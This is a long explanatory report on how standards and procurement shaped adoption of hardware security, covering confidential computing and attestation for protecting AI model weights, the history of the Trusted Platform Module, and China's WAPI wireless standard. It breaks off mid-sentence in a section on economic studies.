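# How standards bodies shape the adoption of hardware security for AI systems

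## Hardware protections, standards bodies and how a voluntary standard becomes a requirement

Hardware security for AI systems means protections that manufacturers build into chips to keep AI models and the data they handle away from people who should not have them. Typical features are encrypted memory, an identity that the manufacturer fixes in each device, and signed reports of the software a machine is running. These features let an AI developer run a model on someone else's computer while limiting what the owner can see. They work only if chips from several manufacturers, cloud companies' software and customers' checks are compatible, and technical standards specify how these parts work together. Most of these standards are voluntary, but some have become conditions of doing business, while others have had little effect on what customers buy.

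### Protecting data while a processor works on it

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit over a network, or in use by a processor. Data at rest and in transit is commonly encrypted, but data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily has to work on it unencrypted. When a language model answers a prompt, the computer combines the prompt with the model's weights. These are the trained numbers that encode what the model can do, so anyone who copies them has the model. Pattern Labs, a security company, and the AI developer Anthropic explain in their design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. They considered homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, not yet mature enough for AI at this scale.

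A model's weights sit in readable form in the server's memory for as long as the model runs. The company that supplies an ordinary rented server can read all of that memory, as the AI developer Cohere explains in its *Security Model*. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a guide from the AI chip maker NVIDIA, says that the model owner suspects the host of copying the weights, the host suspects the tenant's software of being malicious, and the customer whose data goes in has reason to doubt both.

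Confidential computing is the industry's main way to protect data during processing. It runs the work inside an attested, hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or virtual machine that the hardware isolates from the operator, the host operating system and other users. This definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. A TEE must prevent outsiders, including the machine's own administrators and people with physical access to it, from reading or altering the data inside or altering the code. The definition covers GPUs as well as central processors, and phones as well as cloud servers, but it excludes isolation that relies on software alone. The consortium reasons that a breach in one layer of a computer can undo the protections in the layers above, so protection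 should start in the hardware. The exclusion matters commercially because a vendor that isolates workloads only in software cannot call its product confidential computing.

A TEE is of little use to a distant customer who cannot tell whether it is there. An operator can claim to have run the work in one, but Bursell, the consortium's executive director, points out in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that a customer who already distrusted the operator has no reason to believe the claim. Attestation replaces the operator's word with signed evidence from the hardware about its identity and the software it runs. Someone elsewhere checks this evidence, which consists largely of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the software changes.

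Measurements build up in layers as a machine starts. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer to vouch for it. Hardware in that position is a root of trust, meaning that every later security check depends on it behaving correctly.

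AI workloads are harder to protect because the weights move from the central processor to accelerators, chips for AI computation such as GPUs. A TEE that covers only the processor leaves them exposed there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on servers with these GPUs, the protection covers the processor, the link to the GPU, the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs. A simpler arrangement attaches an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because data travels to the GPU unencrypted. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further for production systems, recommending that prompts arrive encrypted and outputs stay encrypted until they reach an authorised recipient.

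### How a rented server obtains the key to a model

Suppose a developer wants to run a proprietary model on somebody else's server. The sequence below combines the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the Confidential Computing Consortium's outline of an attestation exchange.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key stays in a key management service. The developer also measures the approved model-serving program and gives the result to the verifier, the party that will check the attestation evidence. This known-good measurement is a reference value.
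2. The server's operator starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program copies in the encrypted weights, which it cannot yet read.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, a value it has not used before. Inside the TEE the program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements, the challenge and the public key.
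4. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and compares the measurements with the reference values. It also looks for its own challenge in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The relying party, which acts on the verifier's result, decides whether to release the key. Here the relying party is the developer's key management service. If the result satisfies its policy, it encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's temporary public key and sends it over.
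6. Only the TEE holds the matching private key. It recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests. The operator has carried every message without being able to read the weights.

The release decision in step 5 is what makes the exchange effective. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier does nothing for security if nobody checks the results it logs. Control of the key service matters just as much. If the service runs in the developer's account with the same cloud company that supplies the server, an intruder who takes over that account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. Running the key service on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer then has to write code that validates attestation reports correctly,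 which Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect to be difficult.

A matching measurement shows that the approved program is running, but not that the program deserved approval. Establishing that requires auditing the source code and confirming that the compiled program corresponds to it, for instance by compiling the code again and comparing the results.

### What the hardware leaves open

Without breaking into anything, a rival with permission to send requests to a model in a TEE can collect enough answers to train an imitation. Memory encryption does not prevent this, so the developer needs other defences against extraction through the model's ordinary interface.

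Attestation also does not protect against flaws in the approved program, because a vulnerable program produces the measurement that the verifier expects. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code as outside the protection, along with applications that log their users' prompts and dishonest or compromised administrators of the key service. If a developer retires a faulty version of the program but forgets to withdraw its permission to obtain keys, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. Attestation also cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off.

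Attackers may also infer secrets from side channels, such as the power a chip draws or the time a computation takes. In an example from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a cryptographic routine performs one operation for each 0 in a secret number and two for each 1, so a trace of the power use reveals the number.

Buyers are most likely to misunderstand how far confidential computing protects against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic attacks as in scope, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, eavesdropping on the wires between components, or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes long and invasive work, such as scraping a chip open and probing it with an electron microscope. NVIDIA says its confidential-container design does not protect against physical attacks, without distinguishing basic from invasive ones. The consortium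 concedes that there are grey areas that some vendors cover and others do not. It also says its goal is to make attacks uneconomic, but that nation states may judge differently what an attack is worth. This is a serious reservation for model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want, and a standard that only required "confidential computing" would not resolve it.

### Who writes the standards

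The manufacturers started from different designs. StandICT.eu's *Standardisation of Trusted Execution Environments / Confidential Computing* lists technologies from AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA and calls the approaches diverse and often incompatible. Organisations of very different standing are trying to make them more compatible.

Government agencies write some of the texts themselves, such as the draft guidance on confidential AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST invites comments from outsiders but gives them no vote. A private company must follow NIST guidance only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

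Formal standards bodies are recognized by governments or under trade treaties. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one for each country, and a company takes part through its national delegation. The European body ETSI lets companies join directly for a fee. None of these bodies can punish a manufacturer for ignoring a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, fits the category poorly because individuals take part without paying for membership and it decides by consensus instead of formal ballots.

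A consortium is a membership organisation, mostly of companies, without government recognition. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a project of the Linux Foundation, brings together hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Bursell said it had over 50 members and that a start-up with fewer than 100 employees could join free for the first year if it belonged to the Linux Foundation, which he thought cost about $5,000 a year. A consortium has no power over companies that don't join, but staying out can cost them money where its members make or buy most of the relevant chips.

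Small expert groups can move fastest because they do not need a ballot of members or countries, but they have the least formal authority and can only persuade others to follow their recommendations. In 2024, for instance, the research organisation RAND published five security levels for model weights and strongly recommended confidential computing for the top two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic used that recommendation to guide their own design.

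A standard's effect depends on which parts are normative. A product must follow the normative text before its maker can claim conformity, while informative text only explains or suggests. Whole documents can also be normative or informative. The IETF architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, the source of the terms "verifier" and "relying party" as engineers now use them, has the status "Informational". It defines roles but leaves data formats to other specifications, so two products can both use its vocabulary and still be unable to read each other's evidence. An informative text can spread widely if it is useful enough, and NVIDIA bases its key-release workflow on this one.

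### From voluntary text to expectation

Public procurement is the most direct way to turn a voluntary standard into a requirement. Once a government writes a standard into its purchasing rules, suppliers must meet it to sell to that government. Private buyers also get the compliant product when the manufacturer finds it cheaper to build one version than two.

A standard cited in law affects everyone who sells in that market. A regulation can make a standard mandatory. European Union law has a softer form, the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Manufacturers can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their approach is good enough, and many will prefer the certainty of the standard.

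Certification influences buyers who cannot inspect a chip themselves. It is one form of conformity assessment, which also includes testing and declarations that a product meets a standard. The Confidential Computing Consortium mentions several bases for trusting a trusted execution environment (TEE), including the vendor's own statements, community audits of open-source components, evaluation by independent laboratories, and certification by industry or standards bodies. These differ a great deal in what they prove. A certificate becomes an expectation when buyers start to exclude products that lack it, even if no rule requires them to.

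Private contracts can also turn a voluntary standard into a requirement, without government involvement. In NVIDIA's account of a confidential deployment, the parties agree on measured software builds, logging rules, attestation evidence and the policy for releasing keys. They may add third-party audits for sensitive cases. The owner of a valuable model can refuse to send it to hardware that lacks attestation, and the key service enforces this automatically.

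When products depend on each other, the pressure to adopt a standard falls on suppliers rather than buyers. An encrypted connection between a processor and an accelerator requires both to follow the same protocol. The Trusted Computing Group reports that new accelerators support one such protocol, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). A chip maker that omits it may find its product unusable in the servers its customers want to build.

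Default inclusion means that manufacturers ship a feature in every unit. Buyers then receive it whether or not they asked for it, and software companies can begin to rely on it. Inclusion is weak evidence of use, since a security feature can be present in millions of machines without anyone checking its output.

### Why trade law favours international standards

A government can keep out foreign goods with a technical requirement almost as well as with a tariff. If each country required its own encryption method in servers, manufacturers would have to redesign and retest their products for every market, and local firms already using the local method would have an advantage. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* is meant to limit this. It defines a document as a standard if compliance is voluntary and as a technical regulation if compliance is mandatory.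 Member governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

National security is among the legitimate aims. A regulation that serves such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country may try to rebut that presumption. A government can still write its own security standard, but if that standard departs from the international one in a way that could significantly affect trade, the government normally has to notify other members, explain it and take their comments.

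The treaty reserves the term "international body" for organisations open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 a WTO committee added principles for developing international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. Weiss (2016) interprets these principles as making the process the critical test, whatever the body is called. Regulators have more reason to use a company specification once it becomes an international standard, so consortia have a reason to seek approval from ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. The Trusted Computing Group did so for its specification of the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip.

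The WTO agreement has gaps that matter for AI hardware. It does not apply to specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which fall under a separate procurement agreement. This makes procurement attractive to a government that wants to favour a particular security feature without defending a rule for the whole market. The agreement also covers products but not services, so it applies to a rule about imported servers but not to a rule about renting out time on them.

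Five questions help to explain how a standard affected its market. The first is who wrote it, because companies in the drafting group may already have compliant products when it is published. The second is what the normative text requires, which can be much less than the title suggests. The third is how conformity testing works, which determines whether a buyer gets evidence or only a vendor's assurance. The fourth is what created the demand, which is often several of the routes above at once. The fifth is which suppliers the standard excluded, including small vendors that could meet the technical requirement but could not afford the test.

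## The Trusted Platform Module: from industry specification to standard equipment

Nearly every PC maker now fits a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that protects keys and records which software a computer started with. An industry consortium designed it around 2000, when people worried about viruses and stolen credit-card numbers rather than stolen AI models. The TPM brought attestation to ordinary computers. It began as a voluntary specification, and Windows 11 now requires it. ISO, the US Department of Defense and Microsoft all contributed to its spread, to different degrees.

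### What the chip does

According to *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013), the designers wanted a chip that would add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. That limited the chip's memory, so a TPM does not normally store a program's keys. When a program requests a new key, the TPM generates it, encrypts it so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and returns the encrypted key for the program to keep on disk. To use the key later, the program sends it back and the TPM decrypts it inside the chip. A thief who copies the disk therefore cannot decrypt the keys on another machine.

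The record of software sits in the platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only send a measurement, and the TPM then "extends" the register:

new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The sign ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. Each stage of start-up extends the register with its measurement of the next stage before running it, so a malicious bootloader's measurement is already recorded when it gains control. The bootloader can add measurements but cannot remove its own, because it would have to find an input that returns the register to the expected value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. The final value also depends on the order in which the programs are measured.

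A computer can use the registers to protect its own data. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, seals the disk key to specific register values, so the TPM does not release the key if someone has altered the bootloader. The registers also support attestation, much as on a rented AI server. The TPM uses a key reserved for attestation to sign a hash of the verifier's challenge and the register values.

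The TPM does not act on the measurements it records, so a computer with bad measurements still starts unless another component does. It also does not encrypt main memory, so it cannot provide confidential computing by itself. According to *History of the TPM* (Arthur, Challener and Goldman, 2015), the designers left physical protection to the manufacturers. Where the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker can probe the wires that connect it to the motherboard and read the disk key as it passes. The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) therefore advises BitLocker users to add a PIN.

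### Two years to reach most business PCs

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. The Trusted Computing Group, which still maintains the TPM specification, succeeded it in 2003. The companies writing the specification therefore included makers of processors, PCs and the dominant operating system, who would have to build and support the TPM. They still had to get the chip vendors to agree on a common interface. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), the engineer Monty Wiseman recalls five or six competing vendors, each with its own interface, and calls getting them to agree his biggest early challenge.

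The first widely deployed version, TPM 1.1b, came out in 2003. IBM built it into its PCs first, and HP and Dell soon followed. By 2005 it was difficult to find a commercial PC without a TPM, according to Arthur, Challener and Goldman, who all worked on the specification. By "commercial" they probably mean business machines. A 2009 estimate put the total at 100 million TPMs, mostly in high-end laptops. Even so, the chip spread through much of the business market in about two years, before the Pentagon's purchasing rule or ISO's approval.

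Few programs used the Trusted Platform Module. Arthur, Challener and Goldman attribute this to a lack of compelling applications. Osborn and Challener add that the specification was ambiguous in places and too rigid about how software could use keys.

### The Pentagon's rule and the ISO label

Government demand came four years after TPM 1.1b. In July 2007 the Department of Defense's chief information officer issued a memorandum titled *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*. It mostly concerned encrypting laptops and removable storage, but one clause required all new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers to include TPM 1.2 or higher where the technology was available. Anyone who bought a machine without it had to justify the choice in writing.

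The Trusted Computing Group also sought international recognition through a procedure in which national bodies vote on a specification that an outside organisation has already written. Publication required approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC (2009). TPM 1.2 became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, two years after the Pentagon's order and six years after TPM 1.1b. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) expected the new status to encourage more applications, although its announcement described the TPM as already widely available on most PCs.

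The Department of Defense rewrote its TPM rule in March 2014. Its *Cybersecurity* (2014) limited the obligation to machines for which the department's security configuration guides require a TPM. Suppliers had to deliver the TPM switched on, and it had to conform to the Trusted Computing Group's standards. The clause does not mention ISO/IEC 11889, which was by then five years old.

This rule covers only purchasing. The NSA confirms that an office complies if it orders the right machines, even if it never uses their TPMs. The agency accepts a TPM that is a separate chip or is built into another component, such as the processor, but not one that exists only in software.

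### TPM 2.0, China's rival module and the vote at ISO

TPM 1.2 used one hash function, SHA-1, and one encryption method, RSA. Its designers had avoided symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, because US law required exporters of chips that performed it to keep records. They therefore had to fit each key's record into the 256 bytes that a single RSA operation allowed, and David Challener, one of the engineers, recalls that they had about three bits to spare.

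Around 2005, cryptographers published a significant attack on SHA-1. The attack did not apply to the ways the TPM used SHA-1, but attacks on an algorithm improve over time. The obvious replacement, SHA-256, produces a hash 12 bytes longer, which did not fit the TPM's existing design.

The Trusted Computing Group redesigned the module and released TPM 2.0 in 2014, about nine years after the attack. TPM 2.0 encrypts each record with a symmetric key and uses the slower public-key method only to protect that key, so the size of the record matters much less. The group also moved the list of permitted algorithms into a separate table, where it can add an algorithm by assigning it a number, without changing the specification.

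The table also allowed for national algorithms, which mattered most to China. China had developed its own version of TPM 1.2, the Trusted Cryptography Module, using Chinese algorithms: SM2 for public-key cryptography, SM3 for hashing and SMS4 for symmetric encryption. It published only part of the software interface. Osborn and Challener report that Dell and Lenovo put the Chinese module in the machines they sold in China. A global PC maker could therefore keep its Chinese customers by swapping one component, an option that foreign makers of the component did not have.

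ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that catalogues trade barriers, dates China's exclusion of foreign TPMs to 2007, when the country's regulator for commercial cryptography began to treat TPMs as core encryption products. Foreign and foreign-invested companies could not make or sell such products in China. The classification mattered because China had told its trading partners in 2000 that it would allow only Chinese encryption in specialised products whose core function was encryption, but would allow foreign encryption standards in other commercial hardware. A PC is plainly not a specialised encryption product, but a TPM considered on its own arguably is.

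China also restricted foreign suppliers through purchasing rules. Its multi-level protection scheme grades information systems from one to five and, according to ECIPE, barred foreign products from systems at level three and above. Government agencies, banks, telecommunications companies, schools and hospitals issued hundreds of requests for proposals that incorporated the scheme, many at level three. Suppliers such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics lost access to these buyers, and Chinese chip makers gained a protected market, though ECIPE gives no figures for the sales involved.

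China had to publish its algorithms to get them into TPM 2.0. They appeared in the first public draft, but in 2013 members of the Trusted Computing Group were still debating whether to keep them in the final version. Russia, which had banned TPMs, had less success. It had published its algorithms without specifying certain critical parameters, so incompatible implementations existed and the group had no single version to standardise.

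National bodies approved TPM 2.0 in 2015. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favour, including the United States, Japan, France, China and Russia, but not Germany. China's vote is consistent with the idea that allowing national algorithms won support, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia voted in favour with little prospect of having its own algorithms included.

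China continued to write its own standards. On 15 July 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, announced a revision of the national trusted computing specification for servers. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard* (2025) lists the revision as under deliberation. The standard is "recommended" and so formally voluntary, but after the experience with the protection scheme, a foreign server maker would be unwise to assume that Chinese buyers will treat it as optional.

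### Microsoft's requirement

Microsoft took longer than the Pentagon to require the TPM. It first announced that every computer submitted for Windows certification after 1 January 2015 would need TPM 2.0, but in December 2014 it made this optional for most machines. From July 2016 it required new Windows models to include TPM 2.0 and enable it by default. Windows 11, released in 2021, made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement for the operating system itself, 18 years after TPM 1.1b and seven years after TPM 2.0.

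The 2016 rule applied to manufacturers, while the Windows 11 rule also affected people who already owned a computer. A PC with only TPM 1.2 did not meet the minimum requirement. Many other PCs had a suitable TPM that was switched off, and their owners had to turn it on in the firmware settings before they could upgrade.

Microsoft's requirement did not guarantee sales for makers of separate TPM chips, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all offer a TPM that runs as firmware inside the processor. A PC maker can use one of these to meet the requirement without buying another part.

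### Who controls the chip

Critics objected from the start that the technology could secure a computer against its owner. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". If a computer can prove which software it is running, a film distributor or a website can refuse to serve anyone running software it hasn't approved, which might lock owners in to a few approved systems. Critics also feared that companies could use the TPM's unique keys to track individual machines. Governments were suspicious too, and David Grawrock, who chaired the group that wrote the specification, recalls a long effort to win them over. He dismisses much of the criticism as "fearmongering".

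The designers responded to concerns about control by saying that the TPM is passive and responds only to commands from the computer's software. That is true, but the company that supplies the software can refuse service unless those commands are run. The designers did more about privacy. TPM 1.1b relied on an outside authority to certify that a key came from a genuine TPM without revealing which one, but hardly anyone set up such authorities, and privacy groups complained. TPM 1.2 therefore added direct anonymous attestation, a second method of making keys anonymous.

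Germany made the most detailed case against TPM 2.0. Its national standards body, DIN (2014), accepted that the 2009 standard met the German government's requirements and asked that the proposed replacement be withdrawn. It objected that a TPM 2.0 is on when the buyer receives it, that the owner cannot switch it off completely or control some of the keys that govern it, and that anonymous attestation had become optional. DIN also complained that so many different designs could conform to the text that conformity guaranteed very little, and that the fast-track procedure left too little time for proper consultation on a much more complex document. ISO and the IEC published the new edition anyway, but kept the 2009 edition available through 2025 so that users could finish technical work based on it.

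The fear about default activation came true. The Pentagon orders machines with the TPM switched on, Microsoft requires manufacturers to ship them that way, and a computer with its TPM disabled no longer meets the requirements of Windows 11. The complaint about conformity also still applies, because the draft of the next edition, which ISO/IEC registered in July 2026, excludes any particular strength or level of assurance from its scope. A buyer who wants evidence of strength has to look for a separate security certification.

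The TPM did not lock users in to Windows. IBM released an open-source Linux driver early on, and Red Hat's version of Linux can use the TPM for disk encryption. It is less clear whether companies will use TPMs to police software on home computers. In 2015 Stallman considered the TPMs in PCs harmless because the industry had failed to make them work for copy protection, but he later concluded that TPM 2.0 was the threat he had warned about. The NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published the reference values a website would need to easily distinguish an approved configuration from an unfamiliar one. This makes such policing harder, but vendors could publish the values whenever they chose, so their absence does not reliably protect owners.

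### What caused adoption

TPMs were common in business PCs by 2005, before the Pentagon's order, the ISO standard or any Microsoft requirement, so none of these can explain their early adoption. The most likely reasons are that the chip was cheap and that the companies behind the specification also made the computers.

Of the possible reasons for the TPM's spread, ISO approval has the weakest evidence behind it. Microsoft predicted that approval would encourage worldwide adoption (Trusted Computing Group, *TCG Member Microsoft Comments on Recent ISO/IEC Approval for TPM 2.0*, 2015), but most business PCs already had a TPM by then, and neither Pentagon rule relied on ISO approval. The 2009 ISO standard didn't open the Chinese market either, and ECIPE still listed the restrictions there in 2016. The ISO process did give national bodies a vote on the design, and it gave China an opportunity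 to support it. Other standards bodies have since drawn on the TPM. For example, ETSI's TS 104 033 lists it as one way to meet a secure-boot rule.

Servers offer a rough test of the Pentagon's influence because the 2007 order explicitly covered them. Sixteen years later, the NSA's *Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide* still reminded buyers to specify a TPM when ordering servers, on which it was typically an optional extra. The guide says most business laptops and desktops have TPM 2.0 because Microsoft requires it. This suggests that a large customer can get the feature for itself without making it standard for everyone else, although the comparison with laptops and desktops is imperfect because buyers configure servers individually and many servers run Linux.

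Apple's history also supports this conclusion. Apple shipped TPMs in its first Intel-based Macs in 2006, never released an official driver, and soon stopped including them. Its later security hardware, the Secure Enclave, is not compatible with the TPM. Apple controls its own operating system and does not need Microsoft's certification, and it did not return to the TPM in response to either the ISO standard or the Pentagon's rule.

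Microsoft therefore seems to have done the most to make TPM 2.0 standard equipment, although PC makers had already created a market for TPMs and the Pentagon had reinforced it. Microsoft's requirement did much less for attestation. In 2024 the NSA knew of no finished product that combined a TPM's identity and measurements with vendors' reference values to decide automatically which machines to admit to a network. The Trusted Computing Group returned to attestation with a framework in 2026, but no company with Microsoft's leverage had required vendors to publish reference values as a condition of sale.

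## WAPI: a national security standard as a barrier to trade

The WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), a Chinese security protocol for wireless networks, was a more ambitious project than China's Trusted Cryptography Module. In 2003 China announced that it would ban wireless equipment that did not use WAPI. WAPI is the clearest historical test of whether a domestic security standard helps or hurts exports, because China promoted it for years against an international protocol that did the same job. By 2009 it had no sizeable market outside China, and foreign phone makers were adding it to their Wi-Fi phones to get them approved in China.

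### Two ways to secure a wireless network

China had good reason to want better security than Wi-Fi offered at the time. The original scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), used 40-bit keys and made everyone on a network share one key, so attackers could break it easily. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was working on a replacement called 802.11i. China's Ministry of Information Industry set up its own drafting group in August 2001. According to *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), the group included state-controlled research institutes and manufacturers such as Founder, Huawei and Lenovo, and finished the first version of its standard by the end of 2002.

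Both protocols first establish who is connecting and then encrypt the traffic. Under 802.11i, a home network uses a password known to both the device and the access point, which is the radio base station the device connects to. An office can instead have a separate server check each user's credentials. The device and the access point then agree on temporary keys and encrypt the traffic with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a published cipher, in a mode that also reveals tampering.

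WAPI gives both the device and the access point a digital certificate based on elliptic-curve cryptography. A central server checks both certificates, so the user can detect a fake access point and the network can detect an intruder. The device and the access point then encrypt their traffic with SMS4, a Chinese cipher that the government at first kept secret.

WAPI uses elliptic curves to authenticate devices and, like 802.11i, a symmetric cipher to encrypt data. Gao confuses authentication with encryption in calling WAPI more advanced than AES because of its elliptic-curve cryptography. WAPI was very probably an improvement on WEP, but only a small circle could examine its cipher, so outsiders could not confirm that it was as strong as 802.11i.

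### The licence condition and the boycott

In November 2003 two Chinese agencies announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless networking equipment in China unless it complied with WAPI. They soon extended the deadline for foreign companies to 1 June 2004. The government disclosed WAPI's cipher only to designated Chinese companies, and a foreign manufacturer had to license WAPI through one of them. Gao counts eleven such companies, including Founder, Huawei and Lenovo, while Cromer counts two dozen in a 2005 law review article, *China's WAPI Policy*.

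Many of these companies competed with the manufacturers that would need their help. They had no duty to grant a licence, and could charge a high price or ask for a rival's technical secrets in return. Broadcom, then the largest maker of wireless chips, said in January 2004 that it might stay out of China rather than risk its intellectual property. Intel announced in March that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips there. Gao reports, citing a ministry official, that the Chinese side had asked Intel for higher royalties than Intel would accept. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade association, threatened that all its members would stop shipments after the June deadline.

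The threat was serious because China had no adequate substitute for the foreign products. By April 2004 Founder was the only company with certified WAPI equipment, and two ministry officials said its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and were too expensive to produce. A boycott would probably have hurt Chinese laptop makers too, since they depended on foreign chips.

Three senior US administration officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to Beijing in March, and the two governments settled the dispute on 21 April. According to a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies. Gao adds that the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's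 bid for market-economy status at the WTO. Because China got something in return, its retreat does not prove that it expected to lose a legal case.

No WTO panel ruled on the mandate. Cromer argues that it broke the rule that technical regulations must follow an international standard unless that standard would be ineffective. He reasons that most of the world considered Wi-Fi secure enough. This argument is weaker than it looks because the published international standard still relied on WEP when China issued the decree, and IEEE did not ratify 802.11i until 24 June 2004, three weeks after the deadline for foreign companies. Cromer's objection to the licensing rule is stronger because it holds even if WAPI was the better protocol. The government could have licensed WAPI itself to any company on equal terms, so making foreign companies get licenses from their competitors restricted trade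 more than security required.

### The vote at ISO and the IEC

China applied to ISO and the IEC in July 2004 to make WAPI an international standard. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates for a meeting in Orlando that November. In February 2005 the organisers of a meeting in Frankfurt removed WAPI from the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. Experts from both sides met in Beijing in August to try to combine the protocols but could not agree. In October, China and IEEE each submitted its protocol for a five-month ballot.

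The ballot closed on 7 March 2006. By Gao's count, 8 of the 30 countries that voted on WAPI supported it, while 24 of 31 supported 802.11i. InformationWeek reported different figures, 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i, but WAPI lost heavily by either count.

Some national bodies objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed the algorithm, so they could not rule out a back door for reading encrypted traffic. They also objected that it was incompatible with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi. IEEE lobbied hard during the ballot, pointing out that more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i. China accused IEEE of intimidation and appealed without success. The vote is imperfect evidence of distrust, because even a fully published WAPI would have had to compete with a standard that those devices already supported.

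China tried again to make WAPI an international standard, and in November 2008 the responsible ISO/IEC subcommittee circulated *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) to national bodies for a three-month comment period. China resubmitted WAPI in 2010 and withdrew it in November 2011.

### WAPI returns in phones

Government purchasing offered a way around the suspended mandate. In December 2005, three Chinese ministries ordered public bodies to give priority to domestic wireless technology. China considered itself free to do this because it had not joined the WTO's procurement agreement. In 2006 it dropped the rule limiting licences to a few domestic firms, but the main foreign manufacturers still had little interest.

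The government had more leverage over phones because they could not be sold without its approval. Before 2009 it had approved no phones that could connect to the internet over Wi-Fi, so foreign manufacturers disabled the feature in the models they sold in China. In 2009 the industry ministry began to approve Wi-Fi phones, but only if they also supported WAPI. The United States objected in a submission that the WTO published as *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2009). It reported that ministry officials had told US officials about the requirement and said that it was not in any written measure. China had not notified other WTO members of the rule either, so they had no text to comment on.

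Manufacturers complied. Apple's first iPhones for China had no Wi-Fi, but CIO reported that a new phone, apparently an iPhone, supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI. The mobile operator China Unicom began selling iPhones with Wi-Fi in August 2010, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China Unicom to sell Apple’s iPhone with Wi-Fi* (2010). Motorola had introduced two phones with both protocols in 2009. Wang Hongbin, who worked in research and development at Motorola China, told China Daily (2010) that adding WAPI took only a cheap software update. He thought the earlier lack of Wi-Fi had hurt Chinese consumers but not manufacturers. Analysts, however, believed it had made the iPhone less attractive in China, where black-market versions were easy to find.

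Foreign companies refused WAPI in 2004 but accepted it about six years later, probably because the terms had changed. The companies no longer had to get a secret cipher through a competitor, and their phones could support both WAPI and Wi-Fi. China also had some 600 million mobile accounts by then, so leaving the market would have been expensive. This suggests that the boycott was provoked more by the licensing condition than by the separate protocol, although the two cases involved different products (laptop chips and phones) and not all the same companies.

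WAPI did little for Chinese exports. The United States told the WTO in 2009 that it knew of no competitor to Wi-Fi in commercial-scale use anywhere. Although the United States was a party to the dispute, the claim is plausible because buyers outside China had no need for WAPI. Chinese manufacturers could still export ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, so WAPI did not obviously hurt their foreign sales either. The WAPI industry alliance still maintains the protocol. Its *Guides to Wireless Local Area Network Product Engineering Implementation* (2025) cover the use of WAPI with 802.11be, a recent IEEE standard, so WAPI now supplements the 802.11 standards that China once meant it to replace.

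### What economists have measured

A standard can open markets by letting a manufacturer sell one design in many countries. It can also close a market by making the manufacturer pay for a separate design, or get a competitor's permission, before selling there.

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, model the cost side of this difference. Complying with a standard requires a one-off investment, for instance in new designs and tools. If every country has its own standard, a company makes that investment when

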